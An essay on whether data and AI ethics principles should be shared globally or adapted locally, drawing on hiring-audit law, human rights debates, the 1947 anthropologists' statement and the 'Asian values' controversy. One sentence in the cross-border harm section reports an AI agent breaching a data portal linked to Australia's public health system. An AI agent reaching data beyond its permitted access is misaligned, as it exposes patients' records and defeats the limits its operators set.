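# Global or Local Data Ethics: Whether AI Ethics Principles Should Be Imposed Across Communities or Adapted Locally

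## The dispute and its terms

Data ethics is the branch of ethics that studies moral problems arising from data, algorithms (including AI) and related practices, such as programming and professional codes. *What is Data Ethics?* (Floridi and Taddeo, 2016) defines the field in similar terms. One of its long-running disputes is whether the same norms should hold in every community, or whether communities should write their own and adapt what others have written.

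Two rules about race in employment data show the difficulty. In New York City, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate, at a minimum, how the tool selects or scores people in each sex category, each race or ethnicity category, and each combination of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), also forbids auditors to rely on software that infers an applicant's race. In France, employers who survey their staff about diversity may not ask for their race. The French data protection authority, CNIL, set out the limits in its *Recommandation relative au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2025). Employers may not ask "What is your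 racial origin?" or offer a list of ethnic groups to choose from, but they may ask where people were born, or whether they think they belong to a group that suffers unequal treatment because of origin or skin colour.

The rules do not directly conflict, since the French guidance covers staff questionnaires and not audits of hiring software. But a company with offices in both places would need a category for its New York audit that it must keep out of its French surveys. Both sides are concerned about discrimination, and CNIL presents diversity surveys as a tool of equal opportunity. The French ban goes back to a 2007 decision of the Constitutional Council, in a case that members of parliament brought against an immigration bill, as *Race Judicata* (2009) recounts. The Council held that such studies could not be based on ethnic or racial origin without breaching the first article of the constitution.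 Beyond surveys, Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) observe in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that American and European law tend to promote different standards of fairness for automated decisions.

Such conflicts arise because data and AI systems cross borders, while particular legislatures, courts and professions set the norms for them. A search engine or a self-driving car has to work under several regulators, and *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a practical reason for cooperation. Data is also generated unevenly. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) cites an estimate that an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds and an average household in Mozambique none. People in Mozambique may well end up using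 systems that developers trained on data from American households.

### What counts as a standard

A data ethics standard is a written norm for how people may collect, share, build or use data or AI. It can take several forms, which differ in how much they settle and who enforces them.

A principle states a value that people should respect. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted ten principles in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes as a global framework that starts from human rights. A professional code applies to the members of an occupation. For instance, the UN's principles for official statistics require statistical agencies to keep individual records strictly confidential. A technical standard, such as one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a measure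 or procedure precisely enough that an engineer can check a product against it. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a state can punish those who break it.

Fairness takes a different form at each of these levels. As a principle, it leaves nearly everything open. New York's law measures one part of it with the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one category divided by the rate of the category that the tool selects most often. If a tool passes 30 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool that scores badly; whether the employer must stop depends on separate anti-discrimination law. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, report that a state audit in December 2025 found significant gaps in how the city enforces its rule.

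Listing documents side by side can obscure these differences. UNCTAD's *Overview of data principles* (2025), an inventory by the UN's trade and development body, lists the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's binding privacy law, alongside the Feminist Data Principles and the principles of a business alliance. That is fine for an inventory, but treating each entry as equal evidence for or against a shared norm would be a mistake.

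### Universalism, relativism and pluralism

Universalism is the view that some ethical norms are valid for every community, whatever it believes. A universalist may defend a single norm, such as a ban on governments using personal data to hunt down a minority, and leave everything else to local custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines a stronger position, moral objectivism, on which moral judgments are ordinarily true or false absolutely, and reasonable, well-informed people can sometimes know which. *Lost in Translation* (2026) uses the name "value universalism" for a different view, which it criticizes, that words like fairness and transparency keep a stable meaning across contexts. Participants in that study accepted the values but gave them several meanings. A universalist in the first sense could accept both the criticism and this finding.

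Ethical relativism is the view that norms are valid only relative to a culture or community. In ordinary argument the label covers three separate claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes care to pull apart:

- a claim of fact: societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and these disagreements matter more than whatever they agree on;
- a claim about truth: a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group, so that "polygamy is wrong" may be true in one society and false in another;
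- a rule of conduct: people should not interfere with others who act on moral judgments they reject, at least where reason cannot settle the disagreement.

Many arguments about global AI principles move from the fact of disagreement to the truth claim and then to the rule, but each step needs further premises. Two societies may disagree because one of them is mistaken. They may also share a value but apply it under different conditions, as David Wong notes in *Descriptive relativism* (1998). The New York and French rules could well be an example, since New York may be pursuing equal treatment by counting groups and France by refusing to sort people into them. Relativists reply that such explanations will not resolve disputes over the moral status of the foetus, or over sacrificing one innocent person to save a hundred. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to show that a given dispute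 about data is of the same kind.

Some apparent cultural differences have nothing to do with values. Hagerty and Rubinov retell a case in which a doctor in California asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs kept a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The father drove a bus for low pay and could not afford to miss work.

The step from relative truth to non-interference is even weaker. If every norm holds only relative to a culture, so does the norm against interfering, and a culture that prizes conquest has no reason of its own to obey it. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, calls the position contradictory because it demands tolerance everywhere while denying that anything holds everywhere. Most philosophers agree that tolerance does not follow from relativism. It can follow from a universal norm, such as "Every people has the right to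 govern itself," and a critic who rejects foreign AI principles on that ground is not a relativist.

Ethical pluralism holds that several ethical outlooks can be legitimate, though not every outlook is. A pluralist therefore has to say what disqualifies an outlook. Writers disagree about whether pluralism is a form of relativism. Coeckelbergh (2025), surveying the challenges for a global AI ethics, treats it as a moderately relativist answer to universalism. Ess presents it as the way to avoid relativism and warns that a pluralism which merely records differences will slide back into it. Ess's own version, pros hen pluralism, looks for shared norms that cultures interpret differently. The information ethicist Rafael Capurro, whom Bielby quotes in *Comparative Philosophies in Intercultural Information Ethics*, held that universality is a "regulative idea", something to aim at that no moral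 code ever reaches. Capurro denied that this was relativism.

### Content, authority and detail

Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what the norms should say, who has the authority to set them, and how specific the norms shared across communities should be.

Two parties can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. New York and France could agree on content (no discrimination in hiring), each insist on the authority of its own institutions, and disagree only about whether a common norm should specify the categories that an auditor counts. A community may also find nothing wrong with the text of an outside standard but object that nobody consulted it, and redrafting the text will not answer that objection. *Lost in Translation* argues that the problem is tied to power and to whose knowledge counts, and that inviting more people to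 take part does not remove the imbalance. Coeckelbergh points out that countries that see a global rule as another form of colonialism may block its enforcement.

More detailed global principles give more guidance but are harder to agree on. The theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethic of human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. Few would reject this list, partly because it settles so little. Coeckelbergh cites critics who observe that people have invoked dignity both for and against care robots for the elderly. A detailed norm would settle that dispute, but only by adopting one side's conception of dignity.

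Standards shared across communities need not be vague. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that people can sometimes agree on a practical measure while disagreeing about the values behind it. They also expect that whether standards should be global or local will depend on the subject. In health care, region-specific standards may be necessary because cultures may weigh trade-offs differently. With automated targeting in war, each country may gain by pressing ahead with the technology, but the overall result may be less stable without an international agreement.

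### Imposing and adapting

Outsiders impose a standard on a community when they set it and leave the community no realistic way to refuse. A standard that a community adopts voluntarily is not imposed. For example, Latin American and Caribbean countries expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in their Santiago Declaration, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*.

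The clearest way to impose a principle on other communities is through a law that applies outside the place that enacted it. New York City's audit rule covers a fully remote job if the office associated with it is in the city, and it covers an employment agency elsewhere that fills such a job. Conditions on trade or aid are less direct, because a government can refuse them but loses a loan or access to a market if it does. A research contract can work the same way on a small scale, when a funder requires grant partners in another country to use its own consent forms and ethics review.

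Product design is the hardest of these routes to notice, because nobody has to announce a norm. Ess coined the phrase "computer-mediated colonization" for communication technologies that carry their designers' values and styles of communication into other cultures. Similarly, a health app with one consent box for one adult user would treat consent as an individual matter, whatever the families or village councils that use it think. Critics call it ethical imperialism when one culture uses any of these routes to impose its norms on another as if they were universal.

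Adaptation also comes in degrees. People translate a standard when they put it into another language and look for local concepts that express its meaning. They specify it when they fill in what a general norm leaves open, as New York does with its impact ratios. They supplement it when they keep the common norm and add one of their own, as France does with the GDPR. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin but allows it with explicit consent. The French constitutional rule also applies, so the questions it forbids remain unlawful even with consent. It also covers fully anonymous surveys, which the GDPR does not.

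The last possibility is to override the common standard with a local norm. Suspicion of local adaptation is strongest here. Pak-Hang Wong, in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), warns that malign actors can disregard an ethical value, or justify violating it, by pointing to local culture. They may claim that the culture does not value privacy, for example, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention.

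### Which community

"Community" can mean a state, a people, a faith or a profession, and an argument that is strong for one kind may be weak for another.

Much of the debate treats states as the natural unit because they can make and enforce rules, but they are also the units least likely to agree internally. Hagerty and Rubinov stress that cultures are mixed and always changing. They describe a Saudi government system that sent male guardians text messages about women's movements, at a time when women needed a guardian's consent to travel abroad. The system fitted the local rule exactly, yet Saudi women protested against it on Twitter. Calling it an adaptation to "the community's" norms sides with the government against those women.

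A people may live across several states, or inside one that does not share or respect its norms. When cholera killed scores of people in an Indigenous community in Venezuela, officials blamed "indigenous culture" for deaths that resulted from the health ministry's inadequate response. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands and culture. They make this claim largely against such governments, so deferring to the state would defeat it.

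Faiths cross borders more freely and have authority only over believers. In a city of several religions, no one faith's view of privacy can settle the rules for a shared hospital database. Professions differ because people choose to join them, and members in different countries may have more in common with one another than with their neighbours. In 2000, internet researchers began writing ethics guidelines for use across cultures. But the people whose posts they study do not belong to the profession, so agreement among researchers cannot substitute for theirs.

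### From computer ethics to AI principles

The question is older than modern AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued privacy guidelines in 1980, largely because differing national laws threatened to obstruct flows of data, and Deborah Johnson's *Computer Ethics* (1985) tied control over information about oneself to personal autonomy. In the 1990s, scholars began to ask whether that argument would persuade people outside the West. Bielby traces the field of intercultural information ethics to a 1997 UNESCO congress in Monaco, with over two hundred participants from 54 countries, and to a conference series on culture and technology that Ess and Fay Sudweeks founded the next year. The UN took up the theme at its World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005. After 2016, when Floridi and Taddeo defined data ethics, attention moved to AI, and governments,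 companies and professional bodies published dozens of guidelines. The OECD adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, with its 194 member states, followed in 2021. In 2024 the European Union passed its AI Act, which made some of this guidance legally binding.

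## Arguments for common standards and for community authority

Most of the arguments about global AI principles are older than AI. Anthropologists and diplomats made them in the 1940s, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Asian governments raised them again in the 1990s.

### Human rights

The usual argument for common standards runs like this:

- Everyone has certain rights, wherever they live and whatever their government believes.
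- People can use data and AI to violate some of those rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination.
- Therefore norms that prevent such violations should apply everywhere.

In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) make the case for common standards to AI researchers. They worry that researchers, most of them at Western institutions, build Western values into systems used worldwide. To avoid this, they look for an "overlapping consensus", John Rawls's term for agreement on norms among people who support them for different reasons. They think human rights come closest to one, and cite scholarship that finds some support for such rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. People outside the West, including Indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters, have also claimed these rights.

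Critics call human rights parochial, or even a form of neo-imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer that the committee that drafted the 1948 Declaration included members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India, and that a larger group of countries shaped the two covenants of 1966. Anti-colonial movements then used the language of rights against Western powers. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western states have sometimes used human rights claims strategically. Their answer deals well with the charge that rights belong to the West, but it does less to show that everyone who supports a right means the same thing by it. Dignity, for example, is a foundation of the Declaration, but *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (2025) traces it to Western philosophy and Christian tradition, and notes that cultures interpret it differently.

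The philosopher Cansu Canca accepts that nearly everyone endorses the Declaration but doubts that this helps much. In *AI & Global Governance*, Canca (2019) observes that people also agree on ethics when the conversation is general enough, since few oppose health or justice. The difficulty begins when values conflict. Suppose that developers need patients' records to build a diagnostic tool. The tool would serve the right to life, but collecting the records would infringe on the right to privacy. If engineers can find a way to have both, it will be the right choice under any ethical theory. If they cannot, the Declaration offers no answer, because it does not rank the two rights. National laws may settle the matter, but each adds its own country's interpretation, so the decision no longer rests on universal agreement. Canca thinks ethical theory can go further. A utilitarian would look for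 the policy that does the least harm overall, and a Kantian would ask what patients had consented to.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, answered this kind of objection in 2023 by pointing to human rights law, which contains much more than the Declaration. When a state restricts a protest, for instance, the UN Human Rights Committee asks whether the state interfered with the right of assembly, whether the law allowed it to, and whether the interference was necessary and proportionate to a permitted aim such as public safety. In Canca's case, a court could similarly ask whether any law permits the use of the records, whether the developers could manage with anonymous ones, and whether the expected benefit justifies any remaining intrusion.

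So human rights law does have a method for resolving conflicts, but somebody still has to judge how much privacy a faster diagnosis is worth. Chatham House regards this leeway as a strength. Governments have no discretion over torture or slavery, a little over general bans on protest, and more over whether to punish protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life. Two countries could therefore apply the same test to the same diagnostic tool and lawfully reach different answers. Canca's alternative would not produce uniform answers either, because utilitarians and Kantians disagree. Human rights offer a list of interests that no community may ignore and a way of arguing about them, but on most trade-offs they fall well short of a common rule.

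### Cross-border harm and internal dissent

Another argument for common standards, which does not depend on a theory of rights, is that people in one country can use data or AI in ways that harm people in another, whose laws may not reach those responsible. The people at risk are then safe only if both countries accept some of the same norms. In *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity*, an interview with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, Shao (2026) mentions a June 2026 incident in which an AI agent developed by OpenAI breached a data portal linked to Australia's public health-care system. Australian patients can be affected by how carefully an American company tests its agents, although they have no say in the testing.

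Opponents can accept all of this and still deny that the world needs a shared ethics. Countries that disagree about almost everything can sign a treaty on a particular danger or agree on who pays for the damage. The argument also covers only harms that cross a border. If a village clinic shows a woman's test results to her husband, nobody abroad is harmed, so a rule about cross-border harms does not help her.

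One argument for common standards is that they protect dissenters. Members of a community rarely all agree, and the people who set its norms may harm its weaker members, who therefore need a standard that their own authorities cannot rewrite. In *Cross-cultural challenges in generative AI*, Vicsek, Zajko and colleagues (2025) examined how two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Google Bard, respond to homophobic statements. They warn that systems that adapt too closely to local values can conflict with universal human rights. In a country where most people condemn homosexuality, a chatbot that fully adopted the majority's view would repeat that condemnation to gay users.

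Outside protection can backfire, though. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), a report on a workshop about East Asia, describes how local human rights advocates are labelled as creatures of the West who have betrayed their culture. A standard seen as foreign makes that accusation easier. This is a good reason for outsiders to be careful about when they intervene, but it hardly counts against having the standard. If an international norm exists, a woman can decide for herself whether appealing to it would hurt her cause.

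### Wong on culture as an excuse

Governments have a motive to describe repression as part of local culture, and outsiders often cannot check whether it is. A standard that allows an exception whenever a government cites culture will protect nobody from that government. Pak-Hang Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* develops this worry for AI, where the excuse may be that the local culture lacks the value behind a standard or holds a conflicting one.

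If privacy is a human right, people have it even where the local culture attaches little importance to it, and a cultural preference for strong government is no excuse for violating it. Wong sees why this appeals to people who want a universal, enforceable framework, but finds that those who recommend human rights for AI have mostly neglected cultural difference. This is odd, because human rights theorists have long recognized its importance.

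A human rights approach that ignores culture may not transfer easily to "non-Western" settings. Coeckelbergh (2025), who takes up Wong's criticism, adds some reasons: Western countries often shape the human rights agenda, people interpret the same right in conflicting ways, and cultures that put the community first may not see individual rights as important. Ignoring culture also leaves a philosophical gap, because a theory of rights is incomplete unless it explains what role culture plays in it, and even the answer "none" needs an argument. Wong concludes that the human rights approach has to take account of cultural values for both philosophical and instrumental reasons. The Carnegie Council's report gives one instrumental reason, which is that rights are easier to enforce when people see them as coming from within their own culture.

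In this way, Wong repairs the human rights approach without abandoning it. Aggarwal (2020), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics*, likewise reads the article as support for human rights as a global framework, with more weight given to culture. Wong's objections to Ess's pluralism belong to a separate debate about how shared principles can be interpreted locally.

Wong's argument raises the problem of distinguishing sincere appeals to culture from excuses. The legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma, quoted in the Carnegie Council's report, suggests one check. He observes that the sovereign nation-state and human rights are both products of modernity, and that rulers who accept the first and reject the second are choosing whatever suits them. A ministry that imports surveillance cameras and then dismisses privacy law as foreign is open to the same complaint. This check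 identifies hypocrisy, but it would miss a government that sincerely believes in a repressive custom. Wong's later chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), still lists open questions about how rights should accommodate local norms.

### The case for community authority

Supporters of community authority make several arguments, not all of which lead to the same conclusion. Whichever one they use, they also have to say who speaks for the community and what happens to members who disagree.

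The most direct of these arguments is based on self-determination. Peoples have a right to govern themselves, and rules about data and AI increasingly determine how they run their schools, courts and hospitals, so each people should write its own rules. Asian governments relied on a version of this argument in 1993, while preparing for a world conference on human rights. In the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia*, they reiterated that all countries "have the right to determine their political systems".

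The governments wrote "countries", but the argument applies to "peoples". A people's right to be free of foreign rule does not exempt its government from answering to them. The argument is therefore strong when members chose their lawmakers and can remove them, and weak when they did not. Even an elected majority can outvote a minority on every question for generations, and the minority may also be a people with a claim to self-determination, as supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty maintain. Foreigners are even less accountable to the minority, but that does not give the majority a better claim over people who never accepted its authority.

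The argument from local knowledge is that people who live in a place know things that distant rule-makers do not, and that rules written without that knowledge do harm. In *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, interviewees insisted that developers must understand local culture, and one asked whether a proposed system would "respect the culture and tradition of that particular region". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* offers a deeper version of the argument, based on "hermeneutical injustice", which people suffer when they cannot make others understand a wrong because they had little part in shaping the shared vocabulary. On this account, colonial rule disrupted the concepts that many communities use in moral reasoning, so their delegates may attend a negotiation and still fail to get their objection across.

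But local knowledge gives a community a claim to be heard, which is weaker than a claim to decide. The remedy proposed for the Global Digital Compact is that regional perspectives should inform global regulation, which would not require giving communities a veto. Knowledge also varies within a community. A clinic director and a patient with HIV know different things about what happens when a record leaks. Rule-makers who want local knowledge should talk to both, but a national delegation may well consist of directors.

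Other critics say that imported rules fit badly. Every rule rests on assumptions about the people and institutions it will govern, and it may fail or do harm where those assumptions are false. Aggarwal warns that technologies can cause ethical harm and lose public acceptance when the norms in their design conflict with their users' norms. In *Human rights*, Englund (2016) describes activists in Malawi who translated rights into Malawian languages from the top down, without really consulting the people who spoke them. They stressed civil and political liberties over social and economic rights, and the poor majority came to think badly of the idea of human rights. These activists were themselves Malawian, so having local people write the rules does not guarantee a good fit if they come from a small elite.

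A rule may fit a community badly because it is meant to change that community, as a ban on caste discrimination is meant to change a caste society. Whether to adapt a rule therefore depends on what it fails to fit. A consent form that assumes everyone has a private telephone needs rewriting to suit people's circumstances. But rewriting a rule against sharing medical records to suit the habits of husbands or employers would defeat its purpose. Englund also discusses Sally Engle Merry's research on campaigns against gender-based violence in five countries. Merry found that activists needed to know and respect local cultural codes to change what people did. They could adapt their methods a good deal while keeping the same aim.

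Coeckelbergh takes an argument from the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw ethics as an unending process of trial and learning. AI is new, and nobody knows yet which rules work best, so differences between communities are useful. If every community had the same rule, there would be little to compare, and people raised in a single culture may not think of the best options.

To learn from varied rules, though, people need a common measure for comparing results. New York's hiring audits and French staff surveys, for example, cannot provide comparable figures on race, so it is hard to tell which place is reducing discrimination faster. People subject to a policy experiment also have to live with its failures. Someone who objects to a national biometric database usually cannot decline to be in it, and a leak cannot be undone. Supporters could limit experiments to reversible policies that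 people can leave, which seems sensible, but that limit would itself be a common standard.

The last argument is about power, and its best-known statement is nearly eighty years old. Strong countries have long presented their own norms as universal and used them to justify ruling others. If a few countries and companies dominate AI, weaker communities need to be able to refuse the rules that come with it.

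### The 1947 statement and the charge of self-contradiction

The executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) to the UN Commission on Human Rights as a warning about the commission's planned declaration. The statement, written by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, argued that Europeans and Americans had defined freedom and rights narrowly, and had then used doctrines such as the "white man's burden" to exploit other peoples and deny them control of their own affairs. Herskovits noted that slave-owners had written the American Bill of Rights. He predicted that a declaration on the same pattern would not convince "the Indonesian, the African, the Indian, the Chinese".

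The statement rested on three principles. First, individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences. Second, science has found no technique for ranking cultures, and this validates respect for their differences. Third, standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code will to that extent apply less well to humanity as a whole.

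The principle that science cannot rank cultures proves much less than Herskovits wanted. It implies that science cannot show that one culture is inferior, but also that science cannot show that anyone ought to respect other cultures. Julian Steward of Columbia University, commenting on the American Anthropological Association's statement, doubted that his colleagues meant to approve the caste system in India, racial segregation in the United States or the values of Nazi Germany. To exclude such cases, the statement had suggested that people could appeal to "underlying cultural values" against a government that oppressed its citizens or conquered its neighbours. Steward called this exception "the fatal breach in the dyke". Anthropologists must either tolerate everything or disapprove of some cultural values, and their own principle about science had ruled out the grounds they would need for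 disapproval.

Charles Ess's charge that relativism contradicts itself has the same structure. It applies to anyone who claims both that no moral norm is valid for every community and that every community ought to tolerate the others. Herskovits came close to making both claims, since he held that values are relative to cultures while calling for "world-wide standards of freedom and justice". But many people who count as relativists do not make both claims, so the charge does not apply to them.

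| Position | Does the charge refute it? |
|---|---|
| Societies disagree deeply about morality. | No. This describes what people believe and makes no moral demand. |
| A moral judgment is true or justified only relative to a group. | No, provided that its holder does not add a universal duty of tolerance. |
| Moral truth is relative to groups, and every group must tolerate the others. | Yes. The duty of tolerance is the kind of universal norm that the position rules out. |
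| Moral truth is relative to groups, and our own group's norms tell us to be tolerant. | No, but its holder cannot say that an intolerant group is violating a norm that binds it. |
| Tolerance is valid everywhere, and other norms hold only locally. | No. This is universalism with a single universal norm. |

The surviving forms of relativism give little support to community authority, since non-interference does not follow from them without a further premise such as a right to self-determination. Relativism about truth also has trouble accounting for reformers. If an act is right whenever a society approves of it, then a woman who protests against her society's rules is mistaken until her society comes to agree with her. Relativists can reasonably reply that her society's deeper values may support her against its current practice. This reply is close to the one Steward criticized in the 1947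 statement, and it implies that the dominant reading of a culture is only one reading of it. People also belong to several groups at once. A doctor in Lagos may be a Catholic, a Yoruba, a Nigerian and a member of an international profession, so anyone who makes truth relative to "the group" has to say which group counts.

Englund thinks Herskovits deserves a better reputation. Herskovits complained that colonial powers had overlooked "the hard core of similarities between cultures", which a thoroughgoing relativist would be unlikely to say, and his main subject was the history of conquest. The warning also looks prescient because many later leaders in Asia and Africa refused to accept the Declaration as their own. On this reading, the argument about domination does not depend on the relativism.

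The argument for community authority still has to address domination within communities. Englund recalls a remark by Max Gluckman, an anthropologist born in South Africa, that a scholar in Cambridge could comfortably emphasize the differences between cultures, while liberals in South Africa faced a government that used such differences to justify segregation. If a government like that holds the right to refuse foreign norms, the people it oppresses lose outside support without gaining anything in return.

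The anthropologists eventually changed their position. In 1999 the members of the American Anthropological Association adopted a declaration that took the Universal Declaration as its "base line" and accepted a duty to protest when a society denies its own members the chance to realize their humanity. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) treats rights as inherent in human existence, but adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another. This shifts the dispute from whether rights exist to who may interpret them, but leaves open what outsiders should do when a government interprets a right so narrowly that it protects very little.

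### "Asian values" and who speaks for a community

The "Asian values" debate of the 1990s was largely about that question. Before the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, Asian governments agreed in Bangkok that human rights are "universal in nature", but that people should bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion. At Vienna, Singapore's foreign minister warned that universalism could do harm if people used it to mask real diversity. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry went further, saying that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, defended authoritarian government because, he argued, it brought economic success.

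The economist Amartya Sen gave the most influential reply in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He begins with Lee's claim about growth and finds that it depends on a selective list of countries. South Korea and China grew fast under authoritarian governments, but Africa's fastest-growing country was Botswana, a democracy, and systematic studies found no clear relation between authoritarian rule and growth in either direction. Sen adds that political rights help to prevent disasters. No substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press, because voters and journalists press the government to act. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with data systems, where officials may never learn that a welfare algorithm has cut off the wrong families if those families are afraid to complain.

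Sen then questions whether Asia, home to about 60 percent of humanity, has a single set of values. Many individual Japanese evidently follow two traditions, since one almanac listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among the country's 124 million people. The classic texts do not support the official account either. When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." Sen claims that Asian and Western traditions both contain some parts of the modern idea of freedom, along with much that is opposed to it. He does not claim that ancient Asian writers believed in equal freedom for all. Aristotle did not believe in it either, since he excluded women and slaves.

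A defender of Asian values could make the more modest claim that Asians may value freedom but, on average, give order a higher priority. The Carnegie Council's report describes some evidence for this from the political scientist Donald Emmerson, who compared survey answers from four Asian and eighteen Western countries. He tentatively concluded that the Asian respondents gave "somewhat higher priority to order and a somewhat lower one to participation and freedom". He acknowledged that some respondents may have given safe answers or understood the translated words differently. Critics at the workshop also objected to the forced ranking, since poor people can hardly resist rising prices without speaking out.

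Even if the difference is real, an average does not entitle a government to silence those who rank freedom first. Many Asians did rank freedom high. More than 150 non-governmental organizations from the region held their own meeting in Bangkok in 1993, and the *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998) dismissed "Asian Values" as "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. Sen's objection to cultural generalizations also applies to some well-meaning writing about AI. Coeckelbergh, who wants more respect for cultural differences, contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia.

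None of the usual sources for a community's views is entirely reliable. Governments have an interest in how those views are reported, activists may come from a narrow elite, as in Malawi, and surveys average the answers to questions that somebody else chose. The Carnegie Council's report recommends asking which culture is in question and who sets the standards for interpreting it. That is sound advice, but people can only find out if members are free to contradict the official account. The report cites the Thai scholar Sulak Sivaraksa, who argues that reverence for the king takes precedence over free speech in Siamese society, so punishing people for insulting him is acceptable there. Perhaps most Thais agreed, but such punishment also makes it hard to find out how many do.

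Supporters of community authority have their own reason to accept some common standards. A claim that "our people accept this norm" is credible only if the people could have rejected it without punishment. For that, they need the freedom to speak, meet and organize, and to obtain enough information about a data system to form a view of it. Communities that protect these freedoms can still answer many questions differently, such as how long a hospital may keep records and whether families should share in decisions about consent. A community that denies them may still have norms that most members support, but outsiders have little reason to believe its government when it says so.

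### Geopolitics and a global bargain

Even communities with credible spokesmen may fail to agree on a global ethics. Coeckelbergh argues that the main obstacle now is geopolitical and only partly cultural. The United States, the European Union and China each want control over data and AI, and American and Chinese leaders talk about an arms race. The US and the EU invoke human rights in their competition with China, which emphasizes social stability and rejects Western approaches. Nationalist movements weaken international institutions or withdraw from them, and wars destroy the trust necessary for dialogue.

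Coeckelbergh supports this with suggestive examples but does not try to measure how much of the disagreement is cultural and how much is political. The US and the EU, for instance, share a good deal of culture, yet both seek "digital sovereignty". If culture were the main barrier, they should find it easier to agree than they do. If Coeckelbergh is right, intercultural dialogue is also limited in what it can achieve, because a government that benefits from disagreement has little reason to let the dialogue succeed.

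Coeckelbergh would prefer to answer with moral argument and more inclusive institutions, which could start with non-binding agreements, regional consensus and money for poorer countries to take part. If governments will not listen, the fallback is an argument from Thomas Hobbes that does not require them to share any values. Hobbes argued that people without a common government would live in constant conflict, so each has a selfish reason to accept rules if others do. States that race to develop AI without restraint may likewise all end up worse off, and they could agree to a minimal global contract on AI in order to survive and have peace.

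The comparison is weaker than it looks because Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal, since even a weak person can kill a strong one. States are far from equal in AI, and one that expects to win the race has less reason to sign an agreement. Each signatory would also be tempted to cheat. Coeckelbergh considers Henrik Sætra's extension of Hobbes, in which a world government would enforce the peace. But people who fear domination may find a global AI authority the most alarming proposal. Coeckelbergh suggests combining the moral and contractarian arguments, but expects little success without deeper political change.

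Such a bargain would also mainly protect those with something to offer. States could agree not to use AI to attack one another's hospitals while still spying on their own citizens. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, argues that none of the three major regulatory regimes genuinely serves human rights, and a contract among the same powers would give them no new reason to do so. Dissidents and peoples without a state would not be parties to it.

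## Philosophical accounts of shared principles with local interpretations

Most people in this dispute accept some common norms and some local variation, but they disagree about how far the common norms should extend. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and the same product can be acceptable under one and unacceptable under another.

Suppose a company builds a health app in a country where adults consent to their own medical care. The app stores test results, warns users of likely illnesses and, if they tick a box, sends their records to the company to train its models. Each account has one user. The company then wants to sell it in a country where families usually hear a diagnosis and choose a treatment together. Clinics there ask for changes, and the engineers draw up two designs. In the shared account, relatives can read records and discuss decisions, but each adult privately chooses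 what the others see and can change that choice later. In the household account, the head of the family ticks the box for everybody and can read everything. One future user is a 24-year-old woman who takes medicine for depression and does not want her father to find out.

### Thin and thick norms

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the American philosopher Michael Walzer asked how people can support a protest in a country whose culture they barely know. In 1989, marchers in Prague carried signs that called for truth and justice. Americans who saw them on television understood enough to sympathize, although they might have disagreed with the marchers about how a just society should pay for its hospitals. Walzer called what the two groups shared a thin morality, which people can use to argue across cultures, and distinguished it from the thick morality of one community, with its history and detail.

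Walzer thought that thick moralities come first. The thin minimum consists of features that keep recurring in them, and is not a foundation on which each culture builds. RealClearBooks' *Defending Liberalism through 'Thick and Thin'* (2019), a review of the book, gives objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor as examples. The reviewer finds Walzer too optimistic and, in the version published by Law & Liberty, points out that many cultures permit slavery, caste divisions and the abuse of conquered enemies. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies common norms by looking for repetition, because cruelty recurs too. Walzer needs a further reason to include objections to cruelty in the minimum but exclude cruelty itself.

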